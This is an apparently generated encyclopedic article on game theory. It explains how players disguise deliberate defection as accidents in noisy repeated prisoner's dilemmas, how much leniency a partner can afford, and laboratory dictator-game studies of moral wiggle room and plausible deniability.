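# Noise as Cover for Defection and the Exploitation of Lenient Partners

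## How an accident can hide a choice

In game theory, noise is any chance element that makes an observed action or outcome an unreliable guide to what a player chose. A parcel goes missing or a machine fails, and someone who meant to keep an agreement appears to have broken it. An accident here is a harmful outcome that noise produced and the player did not choose. Where accidents happen, a person can also break the agreement on purpose and let the other side think it was an accident. This is a deliberate defection, and cover is the protection from blame or retaliation that it gets because it could have been an accident. Economists and psychologists study cover mostly in laboratory games played for small sums, and historians and political scientists find it in the records of rivals who had agreed to restrain themselves.

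### The game, without noise and with it

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual model of an agreement that each side is tempted to break. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later supplied the story about two prisoners and a prosecutor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) has a second story that is easier to build on. Bill owns a blue cap but likes red better, and Rose owns a red one but likes blue better. They would both be happiest with two caps, and a cap in the wrong colour still beats going without. Each decides whether to hand over their cap or keep it. Each is better off keeping it whatever the other does, yet both do better if they swap than if neither hands over a cap.

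A player who cooperates, by handing over a cap, gives up c so that the partner gains a larger amount, b. A player who defects gives up nothing and gives the partner nothing. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, reports games played by 384 volunteers at Harvard. The numbers in the table come from the game where b was largest relative to c, with c at 2 points and b at 8. Bill's payoff comes before Rose's.

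| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill cooperates** | b − c, b − c (6, 6) | −c, b (−2, 8) |
| **Bill defects** | b, −c (8, −2) | 0, 0 (0, 0) |

In either column, Bill gains 2 points, the cost c, by defecting. If he and Rose meet only once and care only about points, both defect and get nothing, when they could have had 6 each by cooperating.

Repetition changes this. Suppose that after each round there is a probability w that the pair will play another, and that Rose plays Tit for Tat: she cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies Bill's last move. If Bill defects once and then goes back to cooperating, he saves c now and loses b in the next round, when Rose copies him. Defecting is worthwhile only if c is more than w times b. *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (Axelrod, 2000) restates the general theorem, which gives the same condition for these payoffs: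 no strategy does better against Tit for Tat than Tit for Tat itself when w exceeds c/b. Here c/b is 1/4, and Fudenberg and colleagues set w at 7/8, so without noise the threat of a copied defection is more than enough to deter him.

In the main version of the Harvard experiment, a computer changed one intended move in eight to its opposite. Players learned when the computer had changed their own move, but they saw only the move that resulted for their partner, so they could not tell whether a partner who defected had meant to.

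### The partner's dilemma

Rose could decide to tolerate no defections. Game theorists call the extreme version Grim Trigger, which means cooperating until the first defection and then defecting for ever. In theory no strategy deters better, because no punishment is larger. With noise, however, it wrecks cooperation between honest players. If Bill and Rose both intend to cooperate in every round, the chance that both moves come out as intended in any one round is 7/8 times 7/8, or about 77 per cent. The chance that this happens for eight rounds in a row, roughly the average length of a match in the experiment, is about 12 per cent. In the other 88 per cent of cases, at least one accidental defection occurs, and a pair of Grim players would never cooperate again after it.

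Axelrod had seen a similar failure in his computer tournaments. Grim Trigger came 7th out of 14 entries in the first and 52nd out of 62 in the second, where it did worst of all 39 strategies that were never the first to defect. It did badly because other programs tried an occasional defection to test whether it would go unpunished, and Axelrod points out that a little noise causes the same breakdown. The punishment also lowers the Grim player's own score, since the partner soon defects almost as steadily in return.

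Tit for Tat is milder, but an accident disrupts it too. Suppose Rose defects by accident in round 3. Bill copies her defection in round 4, while Rose cooperates. In round 5, Rose copies Bill's defection, while Bill returns to cooperating. They continue to take turns defecting until another accident breaks the pattern, and each averages 3 points a round instead of the 6 they would get from mutual cooperation.

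So Rose might overlook the bad outcome. How reasonable that is depends on how often Bill means to defect. Suppose he means to defect in one round out of ten. Over 80 rounds, he means to defect in 8, and 7 of those come out as defections. He means to cooperate in the other 72, and 9 of those come out as defections by accident. Rose sees 16 defections, of which Bill chose 7. Any single defection is therefore more likely to be an accident than a choice, and if she punishes it, she will more often than not be punishing Bill when he meant to cooperate.

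A dishonest Bill relies on that arithmetic. As long as his defections are rare enough to hide among the accidents, each one gains him 1.5 points on average (he saves 2, except when the computer turns his defection into cooperation), and Rose can't point to any single round as deliberate. If she overlooks everything, he has no reason to keep his defections rare. Timmermans (2021), in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, similarly notes that the strategies that do best among their own kind in a noisy game are usually the most forgiving, and that they are also easier to exploit. Leniency works only up to a limit, which depends on the error rate and the stakes.

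Some players think of exploiting noise on their own. When Fudenberg and colleagues asked their volunteers afterwards how they had played, many wrote that they gave a partner the benefit of the doubt after one defection and defected only after two or three. Others wrote that they cooperated at first to make a good impression, then switched to defection in the hope that the partner would blame the computer. These self-reports show that the idea occurs to players, but not that it earns them more.

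### The vocabulary

Leniency and forgiveness, two terms from the Harvard experiment, describe how a partner responds to defection. Leniency is not retaliating at the first sign of defection, as when a friend cancels dinner an hour beforehand, saying they have a migraine, and you suggest another evening. Forgiveness is returning to cooperation after retaliating, as when you stop lending tools to a neighbour who brought back a broken drill, then lend him your ladder the following spring. A strategy can have one trait without the other. Tit for Tat is forgiving but not lenient, because it retaliates after the first defection and cooperates again once its partner does. A player who waits for three defections in a row and then never cooperates again is lenient but unforgiving.

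Moral wiggle room is any feature of a situation that lets people act selfishly without clearly appearing selfish to others or themselves. For example, when a collection plate is passed along a pew in the dark, nobody can see who put in what. The phrase comes from *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). Participants in the paper's simple sharing game were markedly less generous when they could leave it uncertain how their actions affected someone else than when the effect was plain.

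Plausible deniability means that observers cannot rule out an innocent explanation for what someone did. For example, a colleague who skips a tedious meeting can say that the invitation never arrived, because invitations do sometimes get lost. Excuse-seeking means choosing or inventing an innocent reason in order to act selfishly, as when someone who would rather not give to a charity looks for a story about its wasteful offices. A person can have wiggle room or deniability without trying to and never use it, but excuse-seeking takes some effort, even if only the effort of not looking too closely.

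### Why cover might raise defection

People who defect more when they have cover may do so because they fear retaliation less, because they expect less damage to their social image (how fair they look to others), or because they expect less damage to their self-image (how fair they look to themselves). The behaviour looks the same in all three cases, so experimenters tell the motives apart by removing, one at a time, the people who could react.

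Fear of retaliation can be studied only in games where the partner can retaliate, such as repeated games or the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. In a noisy repeated game, the partner sees only the actual move, but the researchers also see the intended one, so they can tell deliberate defections from accidents. However, noise also lowers the value of cooperation, from 6 points a round to 5.25 in the Harvard game, so people may cooperate less in a noisier game without having thought about cover. A better sign that players are using noise as cover is a pattern in their intended moves, such as defections spaced out to stay below the point at which a lenient partner would react.

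Testing whether people care about their social image requires a game in which the partner cannot respond but can still form an opinion. In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other must accept the division. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, explains why this matters through experiments on what economists call hiding behind a small cake. A proposer who has received a large sum offers half of a small one, and the other player, who does not know which sum it was, takes the offer for an even split. In an ultimatum game, the proposer might do this only because an offer that looks fair is less likely to be rejected. Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner therefore used a dictator game, which 701 members of the public played through the website of the German newspaper *Die Welt*. The sum was either 1,000 or 3,000 euros. When recipients would never learn which,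 7.6 per cent of dictators with the large sum gave exactly 500 euros, compared with 2.6 per cent when recipients would find out. Recipients could not retaliate in either version, so the gap of five percentage points is hard to explain except by a wish to look fair to a stranger. Spiekermann remarks that one might have expected a larger gap.

To test for self-image, the experimenter has to remove the audience too. Dana, Weber and Kuang's best-known design comes close to doing this. The dictator knows their own payoff from each option but not the other person's, which they can reveal for free by clicking a button. Spiekermann reports that 44 per cent did not click, and most of those then took the option that paid themselves more. Larson and Capra's 2009 comment, *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the test double-blind, which in economics usually means that not even the experimenter can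 connect a choice with the person who made it, and confirmed the original result. If people still prefer not to know when nobody else could hold the knowledge against them, the only image left for them to protect is their self-image.

That argument by elimination is weaker than the evidence for the other two motives. People may still feel watched when nobody is watching. Spiekermann also raises a possibility unrelated to appearances, from his own work with Arne Weiss. Some participants may believe that fairness demands a sacrifice only when they are certain it will help. If so, they are applying an undemanding rule in good faith rather than making an excuse. An experiment can rule this out only by checking what the same people think is right when the money is not their own.

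### Chance and vague rules

The examples of noise so far have all involved chance, such as a die, a computer that flips moves, or a parcel lost in the post. People can also hide a defection when nothing random has happened, if nobody agreed what counts as a breach. A tenant who promised to be quiet can hold a party until eleven and claim that eleven is not late.

Spiekermann similarly distinguishes facts about actions and their outcomes from facts about which norm applies. In his example, a frequent flyer who accepts that one ought not to cause needless emissions can avoid learning how much a flight emits, or can settle on the belief that a more lenient norm applies, perhaps because everyone else flies too. He also distinguishes fooling oneself from fooling others. A taxi driver who tells a newly arrived tourist that the locals tip generously is distorting the tourist's beliefs about the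 norm. In 2013, Spiekermann knew of no experiment on this kind of manipulation.

Chance and vague rules can both hide a deliberate defection, but detecting it takes different evidence in each case. For chance, the evidence is a count of defections and a trustworthy figure for how often honest players defect by accident. If the error rate is one in eight, a partner who always means to cooperate will defect four or more times in an eight-round match only about once in ninety matches. A long enough record therefore exposes anyone who uses the excuse too often, even though no single round can.

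A vague rule has no rate to compare against, so counting the tenant's parties will not show whether eleven is late. Comparing the views of people who gain from a reading of the rule with the views of people who do not can reveal bias. In an experiment by Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez that Spiekermann describes, a proposer could split ten dollars evenly with a receiver, take eight and leave two, or toss a coin to decide between those splits. Nearly everyone agreed that the even split was fair and that eight to two was not. But 81 per cent of proposers called the coin fair, against 51 per cent of receivers, and proposers guessed that 76 per cent of receivers would approve. The coin concealed nothing, because everyone saw which option the proposer had picked. The players disagreed about whether a fair-minded person may use a coin in this way, and those who stood to gain were more likely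 to approve.

James Konow's experiment, which Spiekermann also recounts, tests sincerity, which the coin study does not. All participants stuffed the same number of envelopes, but the organisers credited some of them with more money per envelope and said openly that the difference was arbitrary. Those with the higher credit then divided the joint earnings and kept 59 per cent on average. Afterwards they divided money between two strangers in the same two positions. They had nothing at stake this time, but they still gave more to the stranger with the higher credit. A control group that had never divided money for its own benefit split the strangers' earnings equally. So at least some of the favoured players apparently came to believe in the rule that suited them, although Spiekermann concedes that they may merely have sided with the stranger who resembled them.

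Better monitoring makes it harder to blame a deliberate breach on chance, but it cannot settle a dispute over what counts as a breach. That takes careful drafting, which cannot show whether a machine really failed. Agreements between rivals, such as arms treaties or a pause that AI developers might promise one another, tend to leave room for both excuses. A party accused of a breach can say that it was an accident and, if that looks doubtful, that it was never a breach.

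## How much leniency a partner can afford

With a long record, Rose can expose a partner who blames chance too often. But she has to decide what to do about each missing cap well before she has one. Her decision depends on how likely it is that Bill meant to defect and on what he would gain if she let it go.

### What a defection reveals

Suppose that 20 per cent of partners always intend to defect, the rest always intend to cooperate, and chance reverses one action in eight, as in the Harvard experiment. Out of 1,000 partners, 200 are defectors, and 175 of them defect in the first round. Of the 800 cooperators, 100 defect by accident. Rose therefore sees 275 defections, and the probability that a partner who has defected once is a defector is 64 per cent. Of those 275 partners, about 153 defectors and 12 or 13 cooperators will defect again in the second round, so after two defections in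 a row the probability rises to 92 per cent.

On these figures, it seems sensible for Rose to wait for a second defection. But the evidence builds that quickly only because these defectors mean to defect every round. Suppose the 200 bad partners instead mean to defect in only one round out of ten, chosen at random. They then defect in 20 per cent of rounds, against 12.5 per cent for honest partners. The probability that a partner is bad is now only 29 per cent after one defection, 39 per cent after two in a row, and 51 per cent after three in a row.

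Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, built this kind of reasoning into simulated players of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their rule for a single defection is to blame noise only if the partner's prior chance of meaning to cooperate was higher than one minus the error rate. With an error rate of one in eight, that is 87.5 per cent, so Rose, who began at 80 per cent, should suspect intent. For a run of h rounds, they give the largest number of defections that a player should put down to noise:

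k* = ½ × [h + ln(pʰ / (1 − pʰ)) / ln((1 − e) / e)], rounded down

Here e is the error rate and p is the chance, in any one round, that a cooperative partner stays cooperative. With p at 0.95 and e at 1/8, a player looking back over eight rounds should excuse up to four defections, even though an honest partner reaches four in only about one match in ninety. The rule is this tolerant because it compares an honest partner with one who turns hostile and then intends to defect every round. Someone who cheats in two or three rounds out of eight looks more like the honest partner than the hostile one, so the rule will usually excuse him.

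Careful inference can also fail when both sides use it. When 5 per cent of actions were reversed, two of Mahadew and Shock's inferring players cooperated more than two simulated players who took every action at face value. As the error rate rose from 10 to 15 per cent, mutual cooperation between the inferring players collapsed to about a quarter of rounds. Cooperation did not collapse in this way when they played against Tit for Tat, which follows a fixed rule. When one inferring player retaliates by mistake, the other sees real hostility and responds to it, which gives both good reason to be suspicious from then on.

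### What overlooking a defection costs

So far, Rose has treated Bill's intentions as fixed, but he can change them once he knows how she reacts. If she always waits for a second defection before retaliating, some of the honest 80 per cent may notice that they can defect once without punishment. To find out how much she can overlook without making defection worthwhile, suppose she cooperates whenever Bill cooperated in the last round. If he defected, she still cooperates with probability q and otherwise defects once. Game theorists call this strategy generous tit for tat. Let δ be the chance of another round, written as w in Axelrod's condition.

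Bill considers one deliberate defection. If he means to cooperate, he loses c with probability 1 − e. If he means to defect, he loses c only when noise reverses his move, which happens with probability e. Defecting therefore saves him (1 − 2e)c on average.

It also raises the chance that Rose sees a defection from e to 1 − e, an increase of 1 − 2e. When she sees one, she retaliates with probability 1 − q. Chance can reverse her move too, so her decision to retaliate lowers Bill's chance of receiving b by 1 − 2e rather than by one. And there is a next round only with probability δ. His expected loss is δ(1 − 2e)²(1 − q)b. Defection does not pay if the saving is no larger than the loss:

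(1 − 2e)c ≤ δ(1 − 2e)²(1 − q)b

Dividing both sides by 1 − 2e and rearranging gives the limit on leniency:

q ≤ 1 − c / (δ(1 − 2e)b)

With no noise and no leniency, this reduces to Axelrod's condition that δ must be at least c/b. Bill cannot avoid the limit by spacing out his defections, because Rose looks only at his last move and the same calculation applies in every round.

With the Harvard game's continuation probability of 7/8, the largest share of defections that Rose can overlook is as follows.

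| Benefit relative to cost (b/c) | No noise | 1 action in 16 reversed | 1 action in 8 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | 0.24 | 0.13 | none |

In the most rewarding game, where c is 2 points and b is 8, she can overlook about three defections in five. If she overlooks three in four, each deliberate defection saves Bill 1.5 points and loses him about 1, so he should defect in every round. In the game at the bottom right of the table, where c is 2 and b is 3, even retaliating every time is not enough to deter Bill, because a defection saves him 1.5 points and loses him 1.48.

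In each row, the limit falls from left to right as accidents become more common. Honest players need leniency most when accidents are common, but that is also when retaliation is least reliable as a threat, since Rose may fail to carry it out and may retaliate when Bill has done nothing wrong. If the stakes are also low, she has to choose between punishing honest partners often and letting dishonest ones profit.

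Where a player can be lenient without being exploited, however, a moderate amount of leniency recovers most of the payoff lost to noise. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that even arbitrarily low noise makes Tit for Tat do drastically worse, and that some unconditional generosity can repair the damage without exposing a player to exploitation. Two Tit for Tat players who go on long enough spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes, and a lower error rate only delays this. In the game with 2 and 8 points, that again comes to 3 points a round. If both instead overlook defections at the limit of 0.62, they cooperate in 82.5 per cent of rounds and average 4.95 points, close to the 5.25 that two unconditional cooperators would get.

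Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund arrived at generosity through evolutionary models in work published in 1992. *Game Dynamics and Equilibrium Computation in the Population Protocol Model* (2023) credits them, along with Molander, for the idea that generosity is the main remedy for errors in repeated games. When accidents are very rare and the game is almost certain to continue, the limit above becomes 1 − c/b. With the payoffs Axelrod used in his tournaments (5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector), a partner can forgive at most one defection in three. Defecting once gains 2 points and retaliation costs the defector 3, so retaliation has to follow at least two times in three. Sigmund's advice, as reported in Discover's *Forgiveness Math*, was to be neither too tolerant nor too intolerant and to forgive a bad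 turn now and then. *Chaos and the evolution of cooperation*, a later paper by Nowak and Sigmund, found that adding generous tit for tat to a mixed population greatly raised cooperation. It also found that cooperation in such populations can swing up and down unpredictably, so generosity does not guarantee stable cooperation.

The difference between how Rose treats a cooperator and how she treats a defector deters Bill from defecting. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) calls this difference the degree of reciprocity. It is 1 for Tit for Tat and 0 for a player who always cooperates or one who always defects, so neither of the last two gives Bill a reason to cooperate.

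The randomness of Rose's leniency also matters. If she follows the more predictable rule that many of the Harvard volunteers described, retaliating only after two defections in a row, Bill can defect whenever his last move came out as cooperation, and intend to cooperate in the round after a defection. In the game with 2 and 8 points, each defection saves him 1.5 points. He loses points only when an accident in the next round produces a second defection in a row, an average loss of about 0.43. Spacing out his defections this way, which didn't help him against random leniency, gains him more than a point each time.

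### Counting over a long record

A partner who reacts only to the last move or two ignores most of what she knows. Rose could instead count defections and retaliate only when there are too many. Over 40 rounds, an honest partner defects by accident 5 times on average, with a standard deviation of 2.1. If Rose retaliates at 10 defections, she will wrongly punish about 2 per cent of honest partners.

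Suppose Bill deliberately defects in 3 of the 40 rounds. Chance turns some of those defections into cooperation, and he has only 37 other rounds to fail by accident in, so his average count rises only from 5 to 7.25. Rose catches him 14 per cent of the time. She could lower the cut-off to 8 and catch him 43 per cent of the time, but she would wrong an honest partner 12 per cent of the time.

A longer record gives her a much better trade-off. With each cut-off in this table, she wrongs an honest partner about 2 per cent of the time.

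| Rounds | Accidents on average | Cut-off | Chance of catching someone who cheats in 3 rounds out of 40 | Deliberate defections that give an even chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 10 (25%) | 14% | about 6 (15% of rounds) |
| 400 | 50 | 64 (16%) | 91% | about 18 (4.5%) |
| 4,000 | 500 | 543 (13.6%) | almost 100% | about 57 (1.4%) |

Deliberate defections at a steady rate add up in proportion to the number of rounds, but the random spread in the number of accidents grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. A hundred times as many rounds makes the spread ten times as wide, so the number of defections Bill can hide rises from about 6 to about 57 but falls as a share of rounds.

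Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses*, proves a theorem about punishing offences that a person may have committed by accident, such as leaving a source of income off a tax return. The tax authority sees the omission but cannot tell whether the taxpayer forgot. If they meet only once, the authority must either punish honest mistakes or let people evade tax safely. It would prefer to be lenient and have everyone try to be honest, but that outcome is unstable because a taxpayer who expects leniency does better by evading.

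In the repeated version, the authority can have that outcome. It punishes an offence only if the person's past rate of offences is higher than the accident rate α plus a margin that shrinks as the record gets longer. After t periods, the margin is

√(2kα(1 − α) × ln(ln t) / t), where k is any number above 1.

With an accident rate of one in eight and k at 1.1, the authority tolerates offences in about 21 per cent of periods after 40 periods, 16 per cent after 400 and 13.6 per cent after 4,000. A permanent margin, however small, would let people offend deliberately for ever at a rate of half that margin, while being punished only a finite number of times. With no margin, the authority would keep punishing honest people for ever, because their accident rate keeps rising above its average. Rubinstein's margin shrinks just slowly enough that a person who never offends deliberately is almost certainly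 punished only a finite number of times.

The theorem depends on how the players value the future. Rubinstein assumes that they care only about their average result over an endless series of periods, so any finite number of early offences has no effect on that average. Neither do offences that become rarer and rarer, like the 57 that Bill can hide in 4,000 rounds. The authority must also know the accident rate, and a longer record does not make up for a wrong estimate. If Rose believes that chance reverses one action in six when the true figure is one in eight, Bill can deliberately defect in about one round in 18 indefinitely, and his record will look exactly as she expects.

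*Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (Radner, 1985) covers less patient players. An employer sees whether a worker succeeds or fails each period but not how hard the worker tried. The employer pays a steady wage for a review phase of R periods, whatever the results, then checks the total number of successes against a quota. The quota is what an honest worker would achieve on average, minus a margin of error B. If the worker meets it, a new review phase begins. If not, both sides stop cooperating for a penalty phase of M periods, in which the worker makes little effort and the employer uses a less generous pay scheme, and then they start again.

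Radner sets the margin B proportional to R, the length of the review, raised to a power between one half and one. With a power above one half, the margin outgrows the random spread in successes as reviews get longer, and an honest worker's chance of failing falls towards zero. Keeping the power below one also makes the margin a negligible share of a long review, so the worker can slack off only a little. Radner proves that if both sides are patient enough, such reviews bring them as close as they like to the result of full cooperation.

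Long reviews work less well when players are impatient, because a penalty that may come many periods later is a weak threat. The Harvard game, with a 7/8 chance of continuing, lasts 40 rounds only about once in 180 matches, so Rose would seldom get to use her cut-off. If she can learn how Bill has treated other people, she can build a record faster. Economists and biologists call cooperation based on such reports indirect reciprocity. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) shows that generous tit for tat has a natural counterpart in indirect reciprocity.

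A fixed quota creates opportunities to cheat. If Rose punishes at 10 failures in 40 rounds, Bill is safe once he has 31 successes, which an honest player typically reaches around round 35. He can then defect until the review ends. A player who already has 10 failures by round 25 also has no reason to try. Radner suggests giving the worker a share of any success above the quota and lengthening the penalty the further the worker falls short.

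Hiding the score from the worker until the review keeps them from coasting on a known total, but the benefit may be small. In *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025) found that, under fairly general conditions, schemes in which a principal or a mediator observes performance privately gain little over schemes based on public signals. As players become more patient, the shortfall from full efficiency shrinks at a rate of the same order in both.

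### Punishment without a culprit

In all of these schemes, the partner punishes because the record looks bad, and she may believe that the culprit deserves it. Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) describes a case in which everyone knows there is no culprit. It models a cartel of firms that have agreed to hold back production to keep prices high. No firm can see how much the others produce. They all see the market price, but a low price may mean either that a firm has overproduced or that customers are buying less.

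The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all produce competitively for a fixed period, which lowers everyone's profits, and then restrict output again. A firm that secretly overproduces earns more today but raises the chance that the price will fall below the trigger. The agreement holds if the expected loss from that extra risk balances the gain. Every firm can work this out about the others, so nobody overproduces. The firms therefore know that low demand caused every fall in price, but they still punish. In Green and Porter's example, with weekly prices, the price falls below the trigger in 2.5 per cent of normal weeks, and the punishment lasts ten weeks. This is about one price war a year, roughly the rate Porter estimated for American railways in the 1880s.

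The firms must carry out the punishment even though they know that nobody deserves it, because otherwise overproducing would carry no risk and each firm would start doing it. Bill and Rose face the same problem. Suppose they agree that if either cap fails to arrive, both will keep their caps in the next round and then start again. In the game with 2 and 8 points and an error rate of one in eight, that single round of punishment is enough to deter defection. They punish after 23 per cent of cooperative rounds, even though both of them are honest. With b at 4 points instead of 8, they need four rounds of punishment each time. If Rose ever says, correctly, that she knows a missing cap was an accident and that they should carry on, Bill learns that he can defect without being punished.

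Noise can reduce the gains from cooperation even when nobody cheats under cover of accidents. In Green and Porter's model, noise makes defection harder to deter, but the firms respond with punishments just severe enough to deter it, so no firm deliberately defects. They still lose profits in price wars that no firm caused. They may also agree to restrict output less than a monopolist would, because a less ambitious agreement needs fewer and shorter punishments.

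Bill gains by disguising defections as accidents only when Rose's response falls short of what the theory requires. That can happen because she overlooks more than the limit allows, follows a rule that Bill can predict, overestimates the accident rate, or cannot bring herself to punish someone she believes to be innocent. Theory alone cannot establish how often real partners do any of these things. It does imply that a breakdown in cooperation is poor evidence of cheating, since partners who know each other to be honest will have breakdowns too. A long peace is also poor evidence of honesty when Rose is very forgiving, because she may be bearing the losses from Bill's defections.

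## One-shot experiments in which chance can take the blame

Recipients in the dictator game cannot retaliate, so if dictators keep more when chance might have made the division, they must have a reason other than fear of the recipient. Two experiments have added chance to the game in this way, one with a timer and the other with a random draw whose odds the experimenters varied.

### The timer

Dana, Weber and Kuang gave each dictator two options. The fair one paid both players 5, and the unfair one paid the dictator 6 and the recipient 1. When nothing was hidden, 26 per cent of dictators chose the unfair option.

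In the plausible-deniability treatment, a computer picked one of the two options with equal probability if the dictator had not chosen by a cutoff time, which the dictator did not know in advance. The recipient could not tell who had made the choice. *Resisting Moral Wiggle Room* (Van der Weele, Kulisa and colleagues, 2010), which borrowed the design, gives the results. The computer cut off 7 of the 29 dictators. Of the other 22, 12 (55 per cent) chose the unfair option. Including the computer's picks, 59 per cent of pairs ended up with the unfair division.

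The 55 per cent comes closest to measuring deliberate defection under cover. These 12 dictators knowingly chose the unfair option in time, and their only benefit from the timer was that recipients couldn't be sure who or what had made the choice. Dictators who chose in time were unfair about twice as often as dictators without a timer.

The 22 are not a random sample, however, because dictators decided for themselves whether to let the clock run. If all 7 who ran out of time would have chosen fairly in a game without a computer, then 12 of 29 dictators, or 41 per cent, were willing to be unfair. If all 7 would have chosen unfairly, the figure is 19 of 29, or 66 per cent. The increase over the baseline is therefore between 15 and 40 percentage points, before allowing for sampling error.

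Sampling error is large too. Twelve out of 22 is compatible with a true share from about a third to three quarters. The baseline of 26 per cent is also an estimate. If it came from about twenty dictators, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 26 to 55 per cent roughly 6 per cent of the time. The result is suggestive, but it would have changed a good deal if a handful of people had chosen differently.

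Chance also raised the 59 per cent figure somewhat. The figure represents 17 of the 29 pairs. Dictators chose the unfair option in 12 of those 17, so the computer must have picked it in 5 of its 7 turns. On average it would have picked it three or four times, which would lower the total to about 53 per cent.

The 7 dictators whom the computer cut off were probably not just slow. The experimenters had set the timer so that anyone who wanted to choose had enough time. When van der Weele and colleagues put the same kind of timer into a trust game and a game about punishing a partner who takes money, it made no detectable difference to people's choices, and the computer made only 2 of the 256 decisions across both games. A dictator who wanted the most money and cared only about the recipient's opinion had no reason to wait, because waiting paid 5.5 on average, against 6 for choosing the unfair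 option, and the recipient could not tell whether the dictator or the computer had chosen. Van der Weele and colleagues suggest that the dictators may have waited deliberately to protect their self-image, since a dictator who lets the computer choose has not personally chosen to be unfair. That is reasonable, but some of the 7 may have found the choice difficult or been curious to see what the computer would do.

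Chance also gave dictators rather weak cover. The computer would be expected to produce 3.5 unfair outcomes, and dictators produced 12, so a recipient who got 1 and knew these results could have worked out that the dictator was responsible with a probability of about 77 per cent. Dictators may not have thought this through, or it may have been enough for them that the recipient could never be certain.

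With a timer, the players also determine the accident rate. If every dictator had chosen promptly, there would have been no accidents. This makes it hard to say how much cover the treatment provided, or what would happen with more or less of it.

### Copying an accident exactly

In *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, Andreoni and Bernheim (2009) recruited 120 undergraduates from economics courses at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and formed 60 pairs, one of which was lost to attrition. Each pair received $20 for one member, the dictator, to divide. With a probability p set by the experimenters, a random draw overrode the dictator's choice. For half of the pairs, the draw gave the recipient either $1 or $19, with equal chances. For the other half, it gave the recipient either nothing or the whole $20. The players knew p, but the recipient could not see whether the draw had replaced the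 dictator's choice.

Each dictator faced four values of p: 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. They made a choice only after learning that it would count, so they always knew that they were responsible for the result, even when chance could hide their decision from other people. To make other people's opinions matter, the experimenters told participants that at the end everyone in the room would see who the dictators were and how each division had turned out.

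In the pilot study, nature could only harm the recipient, and some dictators made up for it by giving more when the choice was theirs. Making $1 and $19 equally likely removed the reason to compensate. It also meant that nature chose $1 only half the times it intervened, so at p = 0.75 a recipient had a 37.5 per cent chance of getting $1 by accident.

Andreoni and Bernheim had worked out beforehand what people should do in this game if they care about being fair and also about looking fair. In their model, a dictator who gives away a share x of the money gets a total satisfaction of

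F(1 − x, m) + t × G(x − ½)

F is the pleasure the dictator gets from keeping money (1 − x) and from having a good image (m). G is highest at an equal split and falls on either side. The parameter t is how much the dictator cares about fairness, which only the dictator knows. The image m is what the audience infers about t from the size of the gift.

In the game without nature, dictators who care more about fairness give more, partly to distinguish themselves from those who care less. This works only up to half, because a gift of $12 is as unequal as one of $8. The fairest dictators therefore all give exactly $10. Giving $9 saves a dollar but shows that the giver is not among the fairest, so hardly anyone should give slightly less than half. This matches ordinary dictator games, where 20 to 30 per cent of dictators typically give exactly half and gifts just below half are rare.

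When nature sometimes gives $1, a recipient who gets $1 may have been paired with a generous person rather than with someone who chose to keep $19. The audience's opinion of a dictator whose recipient got $1 then combines its opinion of people in general with its opinion of people who would choose $1. As p rises, its opinion of people in general counts for more, the stigma shrinks, and more dictators find it worth giving $1. Those who care least about fairness switch first. Fairer dictators are then under less pressure to give generously to stand apart from them, so some of them cut their gifts too. Andreoni and Bernheim prove that as p rises, the share of dictators giving nature's amount grows and the share giving half shrinks.

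Like most signalling models, their model allows many equilibria, or combinations of gifts and beliefs that sustain each other. They select one with a standard rule under which the audience attributes any unexpected gift to the kind of person with most reason to make it. They acknowledge that other experiments have cast doubt on such rules, so the model's fit to their data only partly supports the reasoning it assumes.

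The agreement is still close. The table covers the 29 dictators for whom nature's low transfer was $1, with head-counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Dictator gave | Nature never intervened | Nature intervened 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 17% (5) | 10% (3) |
| exactly $1 | 3% (1) | 48% (14) |
| exactly $10 | 69% (20) | 34% (10) |
| any other amount | 10% (3) | 7% (2) |

Most of the increase in gifts that matched nature's came at the lower values of p. The increase was statistically significant from p = 0 to 0.25 and from 0.25 to 0.5, but not from 0.5 to 0.75. These tests pool both groups of pairs.

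Fourteen people giving exactly $1 is better evidence of hiding than a general fall in generosity would be. Noise might make people less generous for reasons unrelated to blame, for example because they feel that the outcome is mostly out of their hands or care less about a game that luck often decides. But those reasons would lead them to give $0, $3 or $5, depending on taste. A dictator who wants money and doesn't care about appearances should give $0. Giving $1 instead costs a dollar, and the only benefit is that the gift looks like an accident.

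The other half of the experiment supports this. Where nature gave either nothing or $20, no dictator gave $1 at any value of p, and dictators moved to $0 as p rose. That shift would be harder to interpret alone, because 30 per cent of them gave nothing even when nature never intervened, and a gift of $0 doesn't show whether a dictator is hiding or doesn't care. Where nature could give $1 instead of nothing, two dictators moved from $0 up to $1 at some point as p rose, presumably because they could then blame a $1 gift on nature.

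How good an excuse was it? Let s be the share of dictators who choose $1. When a recipient gets $1, the probability that the dictator chose it is

(1 − p)s / [(1 − p)s + p/2]

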